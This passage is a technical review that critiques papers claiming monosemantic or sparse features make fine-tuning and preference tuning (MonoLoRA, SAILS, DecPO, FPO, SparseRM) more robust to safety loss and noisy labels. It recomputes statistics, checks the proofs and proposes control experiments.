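A simpler explanation for any real benefit is that MonoLoRA changes the model less. With random weights and inputs that are equally likely to be positive or negative, each ReLU halves the mean square of the values passing through it. MonoLoRA's three ReLUs would therefore reduce the mean square to an eighth, making its added term about 35% as long as LoRA's with the same weights. Training can offset this by enlarging the weights, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how large the final updates were.

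A smaller update would tend to preserve whatever the model did before, whether or not its units were interpretable. It could also raise accuracy on SST-2, where training for 20 epochs on 5,000 sentences could easily cause overfitting. The counts of zeros fit this explanation slightly better than one based on monosemanticity. MonoLoRA appeared to help on SST-2, where the adapter was less active on safety prompts than on its own task. It made little difference on Dolly, where the adapter was slightly more active on safety prompts than on its own task. Two cases are too few to rely on, though.

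Fraser and colleagues found related evidence when they trained a model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions (Alpaca is another set of general instructions). Harm rose far less than when they trained it on the datasets' answers. A model presumably needs to change very little to reproduce its own answers.

Three comparisons would test this explanation, and the paper has none of them:

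- LoRA with a rank of 1, 2 or 4, which restricts the update without any ReLU.
- LoRA with fewer steps or a lower learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harm rose consistently at learning rates above 0.00005, half the rate Zhang and colleagues used, and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy.
- LoRA with a matched update size. After training, ABx can be multiplied by a constant below 1, chosen so that its average length equals that of MonoLoRA's added term. This needs no retraining.

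It would be best to record harm after every epoch, because the better adapter after one epoch may not be the better one after five. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while Fraser and colleagues found that it kept rising or stayed level.

Removing the ReLUs one at a time would also help. The version y = W₀x + Aσ(Bx) keeps the eight intermediate values non-negative but lets the added term have either sign. If it performed as well as MonoLoRA, the added term would not need to be non-negative.

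Zhang and colleagues cite another useful baseline, *SaLoRA* (2025), but don't compare MonoLoRA against it. *SaLoRA*, which shares an author with the MonoLoRA paper, adds a fixed matrix that removes any part of the update that lies along the main directions of the model's responses to harmful prompts. This protects safety directly, and the update can still be merged into the weights, unlike MonoLoRA's.

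### Later adapters that use sparsity or autoencoder features

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025), later work by a separate group, gives a better idea of how much sparsity can help. It made the adapter's weights sparse instead of its activations. Of the adapter's two matrices, it kept the one applied to the input fixed at random values and trained only the largest 10% of the entries in the other. This left 4.4 million trainable weights, compared with 84 million for LoRA.

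In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced SAILS, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to initialize LoRA. They found the latents whose average activity differed most between safe and unsafe responses, and used those latents' decoder directions to set the starting values of LoRA's output matrix.

Both groups trained models to refuse harmful requests. The figures below are the percentages of harmful prompts that each model refused (LoRI) or answered safely (SAILS):

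| Method | Model | LoRA | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRI, 90% sparse | Llama-3-8B | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| LoRI, 90% sparse | Mistral-7B | 91.9 | 95.9 |
| SAILS | Gemma-2-2B | 87.6 | 96.8 |
| SAILS | Gemma-2-9B | 92.4 | 99.6 |
| SAILS | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0 | 99.2 |

Sparsity probably explains little of LoRI's gains. DoRA, a non-sparse variant of LoRA, scored 93.6% and 95.3% on the same two models, within a percentage point of LoRI.

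LoRI's more relevant test trained an adapter on safety data and then on another task. LoRA lost much of its safety training, especially after about 170,000 examples of language-understanding tasks, while sparse LoRI kept the most (the paper shows these results only in a chart). LoRI without the sparse mask also resisted forgetting to some extent, and it generally learned the new tasks better than sparse LoRI. This fits the smaller-update explanation, which predicts that a more tightly restricted adapter keeps more old behaviour and learns less. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) fits the same pattern. It removes the adapter layers that move furthest from the original model, and it reports less harm than the fine-tuning methods it was compared with.

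SAILS has the largest gains and the closest connection to monosemantic features, but its models had no safety training to lose, so it tests how well they learn to refuse from 11,532 safety examples rather than how well they retain earlier safety training. It also doesn't include a version that starts from directions found without an autoencoder. Even random directions of the same size would be a useful control, because LoRA's output matrix normally starts at zero and SAILS's does not.

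Wang, Ma and colleagues offer a proof that autoencoder features recover the safety-related directions better than raw activations can. But the proof limits the raw-activation method to one direction, the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations, while the target has r directions. The method's error of √(r − 1) follows from that restriction. Taking several principal components of the raw activations would avoid the restriction, but the proof doesn't cover that method.

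Their ablations on Gemma-2-2B also give little evidence that monosemanticity is the cause. A penalty that kept the adapter close to its starting directions reduced the safety rate from 96.8% to 95.2%. Without the penalty, training rotated those directions by about 41 degrees, so the final adapter no longer matched the features that had made it interpretable. The safety rate was also lower with an autoencoder of about 65,000 latents (94.6%) than with one of 16,000 (96.8%), although Fereidouni and colleagues had found the larger size more monosemantic for the same model.

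Some of the safe answers are also barely coherent. In one example that Wang, Ma and colleagues present as a successful refusal, a user asks how to smuggle drugs across a border, and the model responds with a question about the user's favourite superhero.

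## Preference tuning with decorrelated activations

Preference-tuning data tend to be scarce and noisy because comparisons between answers are expensive to collect and people often disagree about which answer is better. Yan and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO) overfits when there are few pairs, and that their variant, DecPO, reduces this overfitting by making a model's activations more monosemantic. They developed DecPO in response to researchers who wanted to make activations less monosemantic.

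### The case for inhibiting monosemantic neurons

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that introduced non-negative contrastive learning, argued that large models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. A neuron here is one dimension of a layer's activations. Their evidence came from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Switching off neurons that responded to French text worsened predictions of French less in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. They compared monosemantic neurons to rote learning, which a small model needs and a large one can partly replace with more general skills.

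Another explanation for the French result is that a large model may have several monosemantic neurons for French, so switching one off does little harm.

To find monosemantic neurons during training, they scored each neuron's value z for the current input as

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier values. The score is high when the neuron's value is unusual. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 for 2% of inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0196, so it scores 49 whenever it is active. It gets the same score whether those inputs are all in French or half are in French and half are recipes. The score therefore detects neurons that are rarely active, which may or may not be monosemantic.

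Their method replaces the highest-scoring neuron's output with its mean and reverses its training signal:

z′ = −z + (z̄ + z)

Suppose a neuron's output z is usually 1 but rises to 7 for a picture of a cat. The next layer receives z′ = −7 + (1 + 7) = 1. Training treats the bracket as a constant, so if a higher z′ would reduce the loss, the minus sign makes the update lower z, say from 7 to 6. The later layers learn to work without the neuron, and the earlier layers learn to activate it less.

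The gains were small. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the average score of the language model BERT rose from 79.6 to 80.2. Tuning how many neurons to inhibit and how strongly, over 25 combinations, raised it to 80.5. CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, accounted for 43% of the gain from 79.6 to 80.5. On ImageNet, three sizes of an image model gained 0.1 to 0.3 points after tuning. On rainfall forecasting, one error measure fell from 309.96 to 309.94 without tuning and to 298.16 with it.

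Their significance tests gave p-values of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.06, all for the tuned versions. Unless they chose the settings on separate data, these p-values are too low, because the best of 25 settings will usually beat the baseline even if the method does nothing. There is also little direct evidence of inhibition. One training update lowered the monosemanticity scores by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% for ordinary training.

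### The reply

Yan and colleagues objected that monosemanticity does not consistently fall as models get larger. They used a different proxy, the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its input weights. By that measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, as the inhibition hypothesis predicts, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. In the GPT-2 family, the two larger models score higher than the medium one. Yan and colleagues added that such comparisons are unreliable because models also differ in their training data and methods.

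Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), on the other side of the debate, responded with more data in *Learning Towards Emergence*. They applied their own score to six Pythia models and found that, as the models grew, neurons' responses to the feature that activated them most stood out less. The two groups therefore disagree partly because they measure different things, and neither proxy directly shows whether a neuron responds to a single concept.

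The follow-up also tested inhibition during pretraining. Wang, Di and colleagues penalised the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers and trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps. They report that average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by a relative 2.0% without worked examples in the prompt and 2.3% with five, or about one percentage point. For the 410-million-parameter model without examples, inhibition and ordinary dropout both averaged 53.0%, against 52.1% for the unmodified model. The benefit may therefore come from regularisation in general. The same doubt applies to the evidence for encouraging monosemanticity.

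Yan and colleagues then compared models before and after DPO. In GPT-2 models, the bias-based proxy rose in the earlier layers but fell in the later ones. Because Llama models have no bias terms, the researchers instead measured how much activations differed between 1,000 input texts, and found that DPO increased the difference. They concluded that preference tuning makes models more monosemantic and that training should encourage this. But even if DPO raises both monosemanticity and answer quality, the increase in monosemanticity may not cause the better answers.

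They also cited earlier work in which DPO seemed to reduce toxic output by acting on a few neurons dedicated to toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explains only a small part of the effect. In the original model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO and left the rest unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. DPO had slightly shifted the activations of most neurons, 52–58% of them away from the toxic direction and most of the others towards it.

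DPO can also look sparse for reasons unrelated to concepts. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in five models, over 90% of the weight gradients from a preference pair were near zero, compared with 4–20% for ordinary fine-tuning. The preferred and rejected answers often share many words, especially at the start, and the gradients from those words cancel.

### DPO and the added penalty

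For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

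At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, a common choice, and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss is 0.63. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, but never reaches zero. With few pairs, a model can keep lowering it by exploiting accidental features of those pairs. Yan and colleagues want to prevent this overfitting.

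DecPO adds a penalty on the activations z in one layer:

L_dec = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

The matrix zzᵀ contains the similarities between activations, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, and DecPO multiplies it by 0.0001 before adding it to the DPO loss.

The formula doesn't specify whether the matrix compares inputs or neurons. Elsewhere, Yan and colleagues define decorrelation by comparing the activations of different inputs, but the self-supervised methods they cite as precedents compare different neurons. The choice greatly affects the strength of the penalty. If the matrix compares inputs, with one activation vector per input and a batch of eight, it has 56 off-diagonal entries of at most 1, so the weighted penalty can't exceed 0.0056, which is under 1% of the starting DPO loss. If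 it compares all 11,008 such neurons in a layer of Llama-2-7B, the weighted penalty could be about 12,000. Anyone rerunning the experiment should first check which comparison the released code uses.

### What decorrelation measures

Neither version of the penalty measures monosemanticity. For example, two inputs with activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 0, so they are fully decorrelated. After scaling to length 1, their penalty is zero even though both neurons respond to both inputs. The penalty is also zero when it compares neurons instead of inputs, because the two neurons' values are also (1, 1) and (1, −1).

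The penalty can also be high when neurons are monosemantic. If two texts are both toxic and activate only a neuron for toxicity, their activations are (1, 0) and (1, 0). Although each neuron is as monosemantic as possible, the texts have a similarity of 1 and incur a penalty of 2. Training would push their activations apart, for example by making other neurons respond to whatever distinguishes the texts. This matters for preference data, where many prompts concern the same subject.

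More generally, the penalty is unaffected by rotation, the same freedom that ordinary contrastive learning has. Let Z hold the activations, with one row per input. Rotating them with a matrix R turns Z into ZR, and

(ZR)(ZR)ᵀ = Z R Rᵀ Zᵀ = ZZᵀ

so every similarity between inputs stays the same. For similarities between neurons, rotation turns ZᵀZ into RᵀZᵀZR. This is generally a different matrix, but its distance from the identity is unchanged, because rotating the identity gives the identity again. A network with one concept per neuron therefore gets the same penalty as a rotated version that spreads each concept over many neurons. (If the code rescales each neuron separately, this holds exactly only when the penalty is zero.) Other parts of the network do treat neurons individually and could favour one arrangement, but the penalty itself can't.

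Yan and colleagues justify their proxy with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which a matrix W gives each concept a direction. If the directions are at right angles, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. The activations are Z = WX, so ZᵀZ = XᵀDX. This generally differs from D even when XᵀX = I, although Yan and colleagues claim the two are then equal. For example, if D has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and X is a rotation by 45 degrees, ZᵀZ has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere, so the activations are correlated even though the concept directions are at right angles. Right angles also wouldn't be enough to make each neuron represent a single concept, since the directions may not line up with single neurons.

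Their check on sparsity has a similar weakness. They found that DecPO increased the variance across neurons in the deeper layers, and took this to mean that fewer neurons were active. But doubling every activation would quadruple the variance without making any of them zero.

### The results

None of this prevents the penalty from being a useful regulariser. Yan and colleagues compared DecPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers, with DPO, with a simplified version of DPO called SimDPO, and with DPO plus an L1 penalty. They used three datasets. Toxicity has 24,576 training pairs, and its test asks the model to continue offensive text harmlessly. Cognition Reframing asks for positive thoughts about a difficult situation. Sycophancy asks for the answer that does not match a user's stated beliefs. The scores are percentages:

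| Model | Dataset | Prompting only | SFT | DPO | SimDPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | 16.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| | Cognition Reframing | 13.3 | 31.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Sycophancy | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxicity | 18.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Cognition Reframing | 66.7 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
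| | Sycophancy | 44.4 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxicity | 38.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| | Cognition Reframing | 81.0 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| | Sycophancy | 2.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO scored higher than DPO in all nine comparisons, by 7.5 points on average. The L1 penalty, which encourages sparse activations directly, gained only 0.6 points on average. This is some evidence against the view that sparsity explains the improvement.

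The text overstates two of the results. L1 scored 58 on Toxicity with Llama-3, against 57 for DecPO, although the text describes L1 as inferior in every setting. It also says DecPO beat the best baseline, which it names as DPO, by 12 to 13 points on Toxicity with the Llama-2 models. But L1 was the best baseline for the base model, at 50, so the gain there was 6 points.

The results also partly conflict with the explanation. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO overfits by pushing the gap between preferred and rejected answers too far. But DecPO produced a larger gap than DPO on both the training and evaluation pairs. The larger evaluation gap is a good sign, but if DecPO worked by restraining the training gap, that gap should have been smaller than DPO's.

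### The judge

GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer passed, using a short prompt for each dataset. To pass on Toxicity, an answer had to be harmless and continue the text instead of refusing. This explains why the chat version of Llama-2, which often answered with an apology, scored lower than the base model after DPO. A method could also raise the score just by making the model refuse less often, so the chat model's 13-point gain may partly reflect fewer refusals. Separate counts of refusals and toxic continuations would show how much.

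Under the Sycophancy prompt, GPT-3.5 was to return "yes" if an answer was sycophantic. Higher scores are better only if the table counts the "no" answers, and anyone rerunning the evaluation should confirm that it does. If so, an incoherent answer could also pass, since it would not agree with the user. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges generally agree with people, but they report no human check on these three tasks.

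### How many test items there were

Yan and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but all 18 Toxicity scores are whole numbers, which suggests 100 prompts. Odd scores such as 43 and 57 rule out 50 prompts for those entries. However, 15 of the 18 scores are even, and that many even scores would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time if every entry used 100 prompts. Some entries, including all those for the Llama-2 base model, may therefore come from 50 prompts.

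For Sycophancy, 15 of the 18 scores are multiples of 1/45. The other three, 68, 67 and 74, are the Llama-2 chat model's scores with DPO, L1 and DecPO, so these methods may have had a different test set from the others in the same row. For Cognition Reframing, the base model's scores are consistent with a test set of 180 items, but most of the other two models' scores are not.

If these sizes are right, the gains of DecPO over DPO have the following 95% intervals, treating the two sets of answers as independent:

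| Model and dataset | DPO | DecPO | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Toxicity | 44 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 12 | −2 to +26 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Toxicity | 30 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 13 | 0 to +26 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Toxicity | 56 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 1 | −13 to +15 |
| Llama-2-7B, Cognition Reframing | 82 of 180 | 96 of 180 | 8 | −3 to +18 |
| Llama-2-7B, Sycophancy | 5 of 45 | 10 of 45 | 11 | −4 to +26 |
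| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sycophancy | 6 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 4 | −11 to +19 |

For the first row, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56/100 + 0.56 × 0.44/100), or 7.0 points, so the interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 7.0 points. With 50 prompts, it would run from −7 to +31. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt would probably narrow these intervals, but would require the individual judgements. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, and the results table gives no spreads.

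Only the second of these gains is close to significant on its own, but together they are stronger evidence. The two Llama-2 gains on Toxicity average 12.5 points, with an interval of about 3 to 22. If DecPO were no better than DPO, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine comparisons, assuming they are independent and have no ties.

A larger test would be easy to run. Yan and colleagues drew their test prompts from a challenge set of 1,199. Yang and colleagues trained on the same 24,576 pairs as Yan and colleagues but tested on the full set. With all 1,199 prompts, the interval around a 12-point gain would be about 8 to 16 points.

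### Which layer received the penalty

That calculation assumes that DecPO had no more chances to do well than DPO did, which may be false. The penalty applies to only one layer, and Yan and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on which one. The middle layers worked best for Toxicity, and very early layers for Cognition Reframing. They don't state how they chose the layer for the main results. If they picked the layer with the best test score for each dataset, DecPO had many attempts to DPO's one.

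With 100 prompts and a true score of 44%, chance typically moves a single score by about 5 points. If DecPO had no effect and the scores at ten layers varied independently, the best of the ten would be about 7.6 points too high on average, which is about as large as DecPO's average gain. The real bias would be smaller, because the layers share test prompts and their scores tend to move together, but it could still account for DecPO's lead in all nine comparisons.

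Choosing the layer on separate validation prompts would remove this problem. It would also be fairer to give DPO the same number of attempts, for example by trying several values of β or several stopping points. Yan and colleagues found that decorrelation rose quickly during DPO and then fell, which they interpret as overfitting. Stopping DPO earlier might therefore give some of the same benefit.

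Even a clean result would leave open the question of scarce or noisy data. Yan and colleagues attribute some of DPO's failures to small datasets, but they didn't vary the number of pairs within a dataset or add label noise by swapping preferred and rejected answers. If 20% of pairs were swapped, the right order would still be four times as common as the wrong one. At 50%, the labels would carry no information, because each pair has only two possible orders and both would be equally common.

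### Preference tuning with sparse autoencoder features

Later methods use features that are more plausibly monosemantic. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) introduced feature-level constrained preference optimisation (FPO). Its co-authors Hanqi Yan and Yulan He also worked on DecPO. FPO passes each answer's activations through a sparse autoencoder, averages the latents over the answer, and compares the largest ones with those of the starting model. A penalty in the loss limits how far these latents can move, particularly for rejected answers.

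Yin and colleagues report that FPO improves win rate by over 5 points compared with a model that had no preference tuning. GPT-4 Turbo preferred FPO's answers to DPO's only 50.8–51.7% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 51.0–51.2% for Gemma-2-9B. The two benchmarks behind these figures have 805 and 500 questions, so chance alone could move a win rate by 3 or 4 points.

The more informative comparison is with TDPO-2, which constrains the model's full output probabilities and uses no sparse features. On the larger model, FPO's win rates against it were 49.5–50.2%. FPO ranked the preferred answer first 64.1% of the time, TDPO-2 64.2%, and DPO 59.9%. The constraint therefore seems to help with or without sparse features, much as Morelli and colleagues found for image models. FPO's main advantage over TDPO-2 is that it needs about 17% less memory.

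Sparse features did allow more selective control. When Yin and colleagues constrained only the latents related to French, the share of French output fell from 80% to 3%, while German remained at 45% and Italian at 50%. Constraining safety-related latents raised the success rate of attacks from 30% to 80%, and constraining harmful ones lowered it to 5%. These results suggest that the latents correspond to real concepts, but they don't show that a model using them learns better from poor data.

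### Reward models trained on few pairs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing scarce data in *SparseRM*. They trained a reward model, which scores answers so that other training can favour the better ones, on about 1,000 labelled pairs per dataset. For each latent in a sparse autoencoder, they compared how often it was active for preferred and rejected answers. They kept the 128 latents most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They then measured how far the language model's ordinary activations pointed in each of these 256 latents' directions, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

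With Gemma-2-9B, the reward model picked the preferred answer this often, depending on its input:

| Dataset | Values of the latents | Random directions | Selected autoencoder directions | All ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Red-Teaming | 88.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 91.4 | 90.7 | 93.6 | 93.6 |

The latents' values, the only sparse features in the table, did about as well as random directions and worse than ordinary activations. Liu and colleagues suggest that so few latents are active at a time that they leave out much of the relevant information. The selected directions did better, but measurements along them are dense, since almost any activation has a nonzero component along each direction. They still did no better than ordinary activations, even though the training set was small.

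Their second experiment resembles a test of noisy preferences. They asked Gemma-2-9B to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, which it sometimes got wrong, and used the reward model to discard pairs that seemed to be in the wrong order. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO:

| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
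| Reward model on ordinary activations | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Reward model on autoencoder directions | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

The autoencoder version scored higher on all three datasets, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to features that are more robust to changes in the data. But the SafeRLHF test has 1,000 items, so the interval for its 1.2-point gain is about −2 to +5. The comparison also lacks a filter that uses random directions, which would show how much of the small gain comes from reducing the activations to 256 numbers. That reduction may by itself limit overfitting with only 1,000 pairs.

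Other researchers use autoencoder features mainly to inspect or steer a model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that people can trace each score to a few features. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes an adapter that learns from preference data how to adjust the features. *DSPA* (2026) adjusts them differently for each prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *SAFER* (2025) uses a reward model's safety-related features to guide both the deliberate corruption and the cleaning of preference data. Such features could help find bad labels even if training on them did not make a model more resistant to the bad labels that remained.

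## The proposed explanation: a toy model of shared dimensions

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed features, which share dimensions, separate classes better when labels are correct but lose more of that separation as the share of wrong labels grows. This would explain why wrong labels might do less damage to classifiers that use monosemantic features. They support the proposal with a simulation, two theorems about an even smaller example, and a comparison of images that a classifier got right with images it got wrong. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

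### Forty concepts in twenty dimensions

The simulation adapts the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero with probability S = 0.2 and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The label is the concept with the largest number, so there are 40 classes. A matrix W compresses the input x to 20 numbers, and its transpose expands them again:

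h = WᵀWx

In the monosemantic version, 20 concepts have a dimension each and the other 20 disappear. In the polysemantic version, W keeps traces of more than 20 concepts, which have to share dimensions. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each version of h and measured the share of new inputs it labelled correctly:

| Features | Correct training labels | 90% wrong training labels | Noise added to test inputs |
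|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Polysemantic | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The polysemantic features are 8 points more accurate than the monosemantic features when the labels are correct, but 5 points less accurate when the labels are noisy. They lose 55% of their accuracy to label noise, compared with 38% for the monosemantic features. At this noise rate, the correct label is still 4.3 times as common as any wrong one, so it can still be learned.

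The monosemantic score of 0.50 is the maximum possible, because the 20 concepts that were kept include the largest one only half the time, and lucky guesses in the other cases raise the best possible accuracy to just 50.1%. On ImageNet-100, non-negative features matched ordinary ones when the labels were correct, so they showed no sign of having discarded half of what the classifier needed. The simulation reproduces the reversal, but only by giving monosemantic features a disadvantage they didn't have in the main experiment.

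Setting S = 0.2 is also odd, because it makes each concept present 80% of the time, and the original toy network didn't share dimensions when concepts were usually present. Elhage and colleagues also explain on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website, that superposition needs a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, to filter out interference, but the formula for h has none. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives similar conditions and adds that frequent features may need cleaner directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested shared dimensions where interference is worst and a network would have little reason to share them.

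They also don't explain how one training objective produced both versions. They trained W to reconstruct x and mention no weighting that would make some concepts matter more. Without such weighting, keeping 20 concepts and dropping 20 leaves an average squared error of 5.3, while the best linear compression to 20 dimensions leaves 2.1. (These two figures, like the 50.1% above, are new calculations from the description of the simulation.) The stated objective therefore doesn't favour the monosemantic version, and the researchers must have added something to obtain it.

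Anyone rerunning the simulation will have to guess several other settings. The paper doesn't report the number of training examples or how much the results varied between runs. The instructions for the released code, PKU-ML's *Monosemanticity-Robustness*, include commands for the image experiments but not for the toy model.

Real features may be mixed for reasons that the toy model leaves out. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which a sparsity penalty or noise inside the network produced polysemantic features even though there were enough dimensions. Ordinary contrastive features can be mixed because rotating them doesn't change their loss. In these cases, mixed features don't necessarily hold more concepts than clean ones would, and the trade-off in the simulation doesn't apply.

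### The two theorems

For their proofs, Zhang and colleagues reduced the model to two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and a single dimension. The label y is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂, and 0 otherwise. The monosemantic feature is x₁ alone, and the polysemantic feature is x₁ − x₂. The subtraction copies an arrangement Elhage and colleagues found, in which two concepts share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

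To compare the features, they use

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the feature's averages in the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within them. A high J is supposed to mean that a linear classifier can separate the classes easily. With correct labels and S = 0.2, the values are:

| | Average, y = 0 | Average, y = 1 | Δμ | σ₀ | σ₁ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
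| x₁ | 0.205 | 0.611 | 0.406 | 0.246 | 0.266 | 6.20 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.359 | 0.389 | 0.748 | 0.276 | 0.266 | 10.16 |

Their first theorem (4.1) compares the two kinds of feature. The polysemantic feature, x₁ − x₂, separates the classes better because it contains both concepts and the label depends on both.

The second theorem (4.2) adds label noise. If 25% of the labels are flipped, 27% of the examples labelled 1 and 24% of those labelled 0 belong in the other class. This mixing pulls the two averages together, halving Δμ for both features, and widens the spread within each labelled group. Zhang and colleagues prove that J falls by a larger proportion for x₁ − x₂ than for x₁ at any noise rate below 50%. They also state that x₁ has the higher J at noise rates of 25% and above, and they use this crossover to explain the reversal in the simulation.

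Recomputing J at 25% noise gives 2.10 for x₁ and 2.09 for x₁ − x₂. The two are equal at a noise rate of about 24.3%, so the stated crossover is right for this measure.

In the published proof's formula for the spread under noise, two of the four mixing weights mistakenly have 1 + S² where the preceding lemma gives 1 − S², so the weights for each group don't add up to 1. The printed formula would move the crossover to about 13%. The stated 25% fits the correct weights, which suggests that the mistake is in the write-up and not in the underlying calculation. The October 2024 version has the same mistake.

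### Why the crossover disappears

A more serious problem is that J depends on the units of the feature. Doubling a feature doubles Δμ but quadruples σ₀σ₁, so J is halved. The classes are no harder to separate, since a classifier can compensate by halving its weight. If the polysemantic feature is written as (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so that its weight vector has the same length as that of x₁, its J is 2.96 at 25% noise and higher than that of x₁ at every noise rate below 50%.

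Zhang and colleagues say they borrowed the idea from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. Its usual criterion is Δμ²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), in which the units cancel. The table gives both measures and the accuracy of the best possible classifier for each feature. Of these values, Zhang and colleagues published only those of J with correct labels. The rest are new calculations from the distributions in the theorems.

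| Wrong labels | J: x₁ | J: x₁ − x₂ | Scale-free ratio: x₁ | Scale-free ratio: x₁ − x₂ | Best accuracy: x₁ | Best accuracy: x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.20 | 10.16 | 1.25 | 3.80 | 77% | 100% |
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 77% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 77% | 100% |

On the scale-free ratio, the polysemantic feature is ahead at every noise rate, by a factor of at least 1.7.

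The problem is clearer from the accuracies. The label is whether x₁ exceeds x₂, so the sign of the polysemantic feature, x₁ − x₂, gives it exactly. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, most examples on each side of zero still have the correct label, so the best threshold stays at zero. The best rule using only the monosemantic feature, x₁, predicts 1 when x₁ is above 0.375 and is right 77% of the time, and noise doesn't move that threshold either. So with plenty of data, the polysemantic feature remains perfectly accurate at any noise level below one half, compared with 77% for the monosemantic one.

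The argument still fails when data is scarce. Suppose we have only 100 examples, a quarter of them mislabelled, and we set the threshold halfway between the averages of the two labelled groups. For x₁ − x₂, that threshold is typically about 0.04 from zero, and the classifier is right about 95% of the time.

The remaining evidence is the polysemantic feature's larger relative decline. At 25% noise it keeps 21% of its original J, against 34% for x₁, and 10% of its original scale-free ratio, against 17%. But relative decline is a poor measure of vulnerability because it is larger for features that separated the classes better to begin with. When wrong labels mix two groups, the spread within each group grows with the distance between them. A feature that was always 0 for one class and always 1 for the other would separate the classes perfectly, yet it would have the largest possible relative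 decline, from an infinite J with correct labels to about 2.7 at 25% noise.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues extended the relative-decline result to mixtures x₁ − wx₂, with w between 0 and 1. These mixtures all subtract the second concept, which suits a label based on which concept is larger. A dimension that adds them, x₁ + x₂, is just as polysemantic but gives an accuracy of only 52%. It is also arguably closer to the mixed dimensions in real networks that respond strongly to both deer and aeroplanes. So the theorems compare a feature that happens to fit the task with one that fits it less well, and a different choice of label or mixture would reverse the result.

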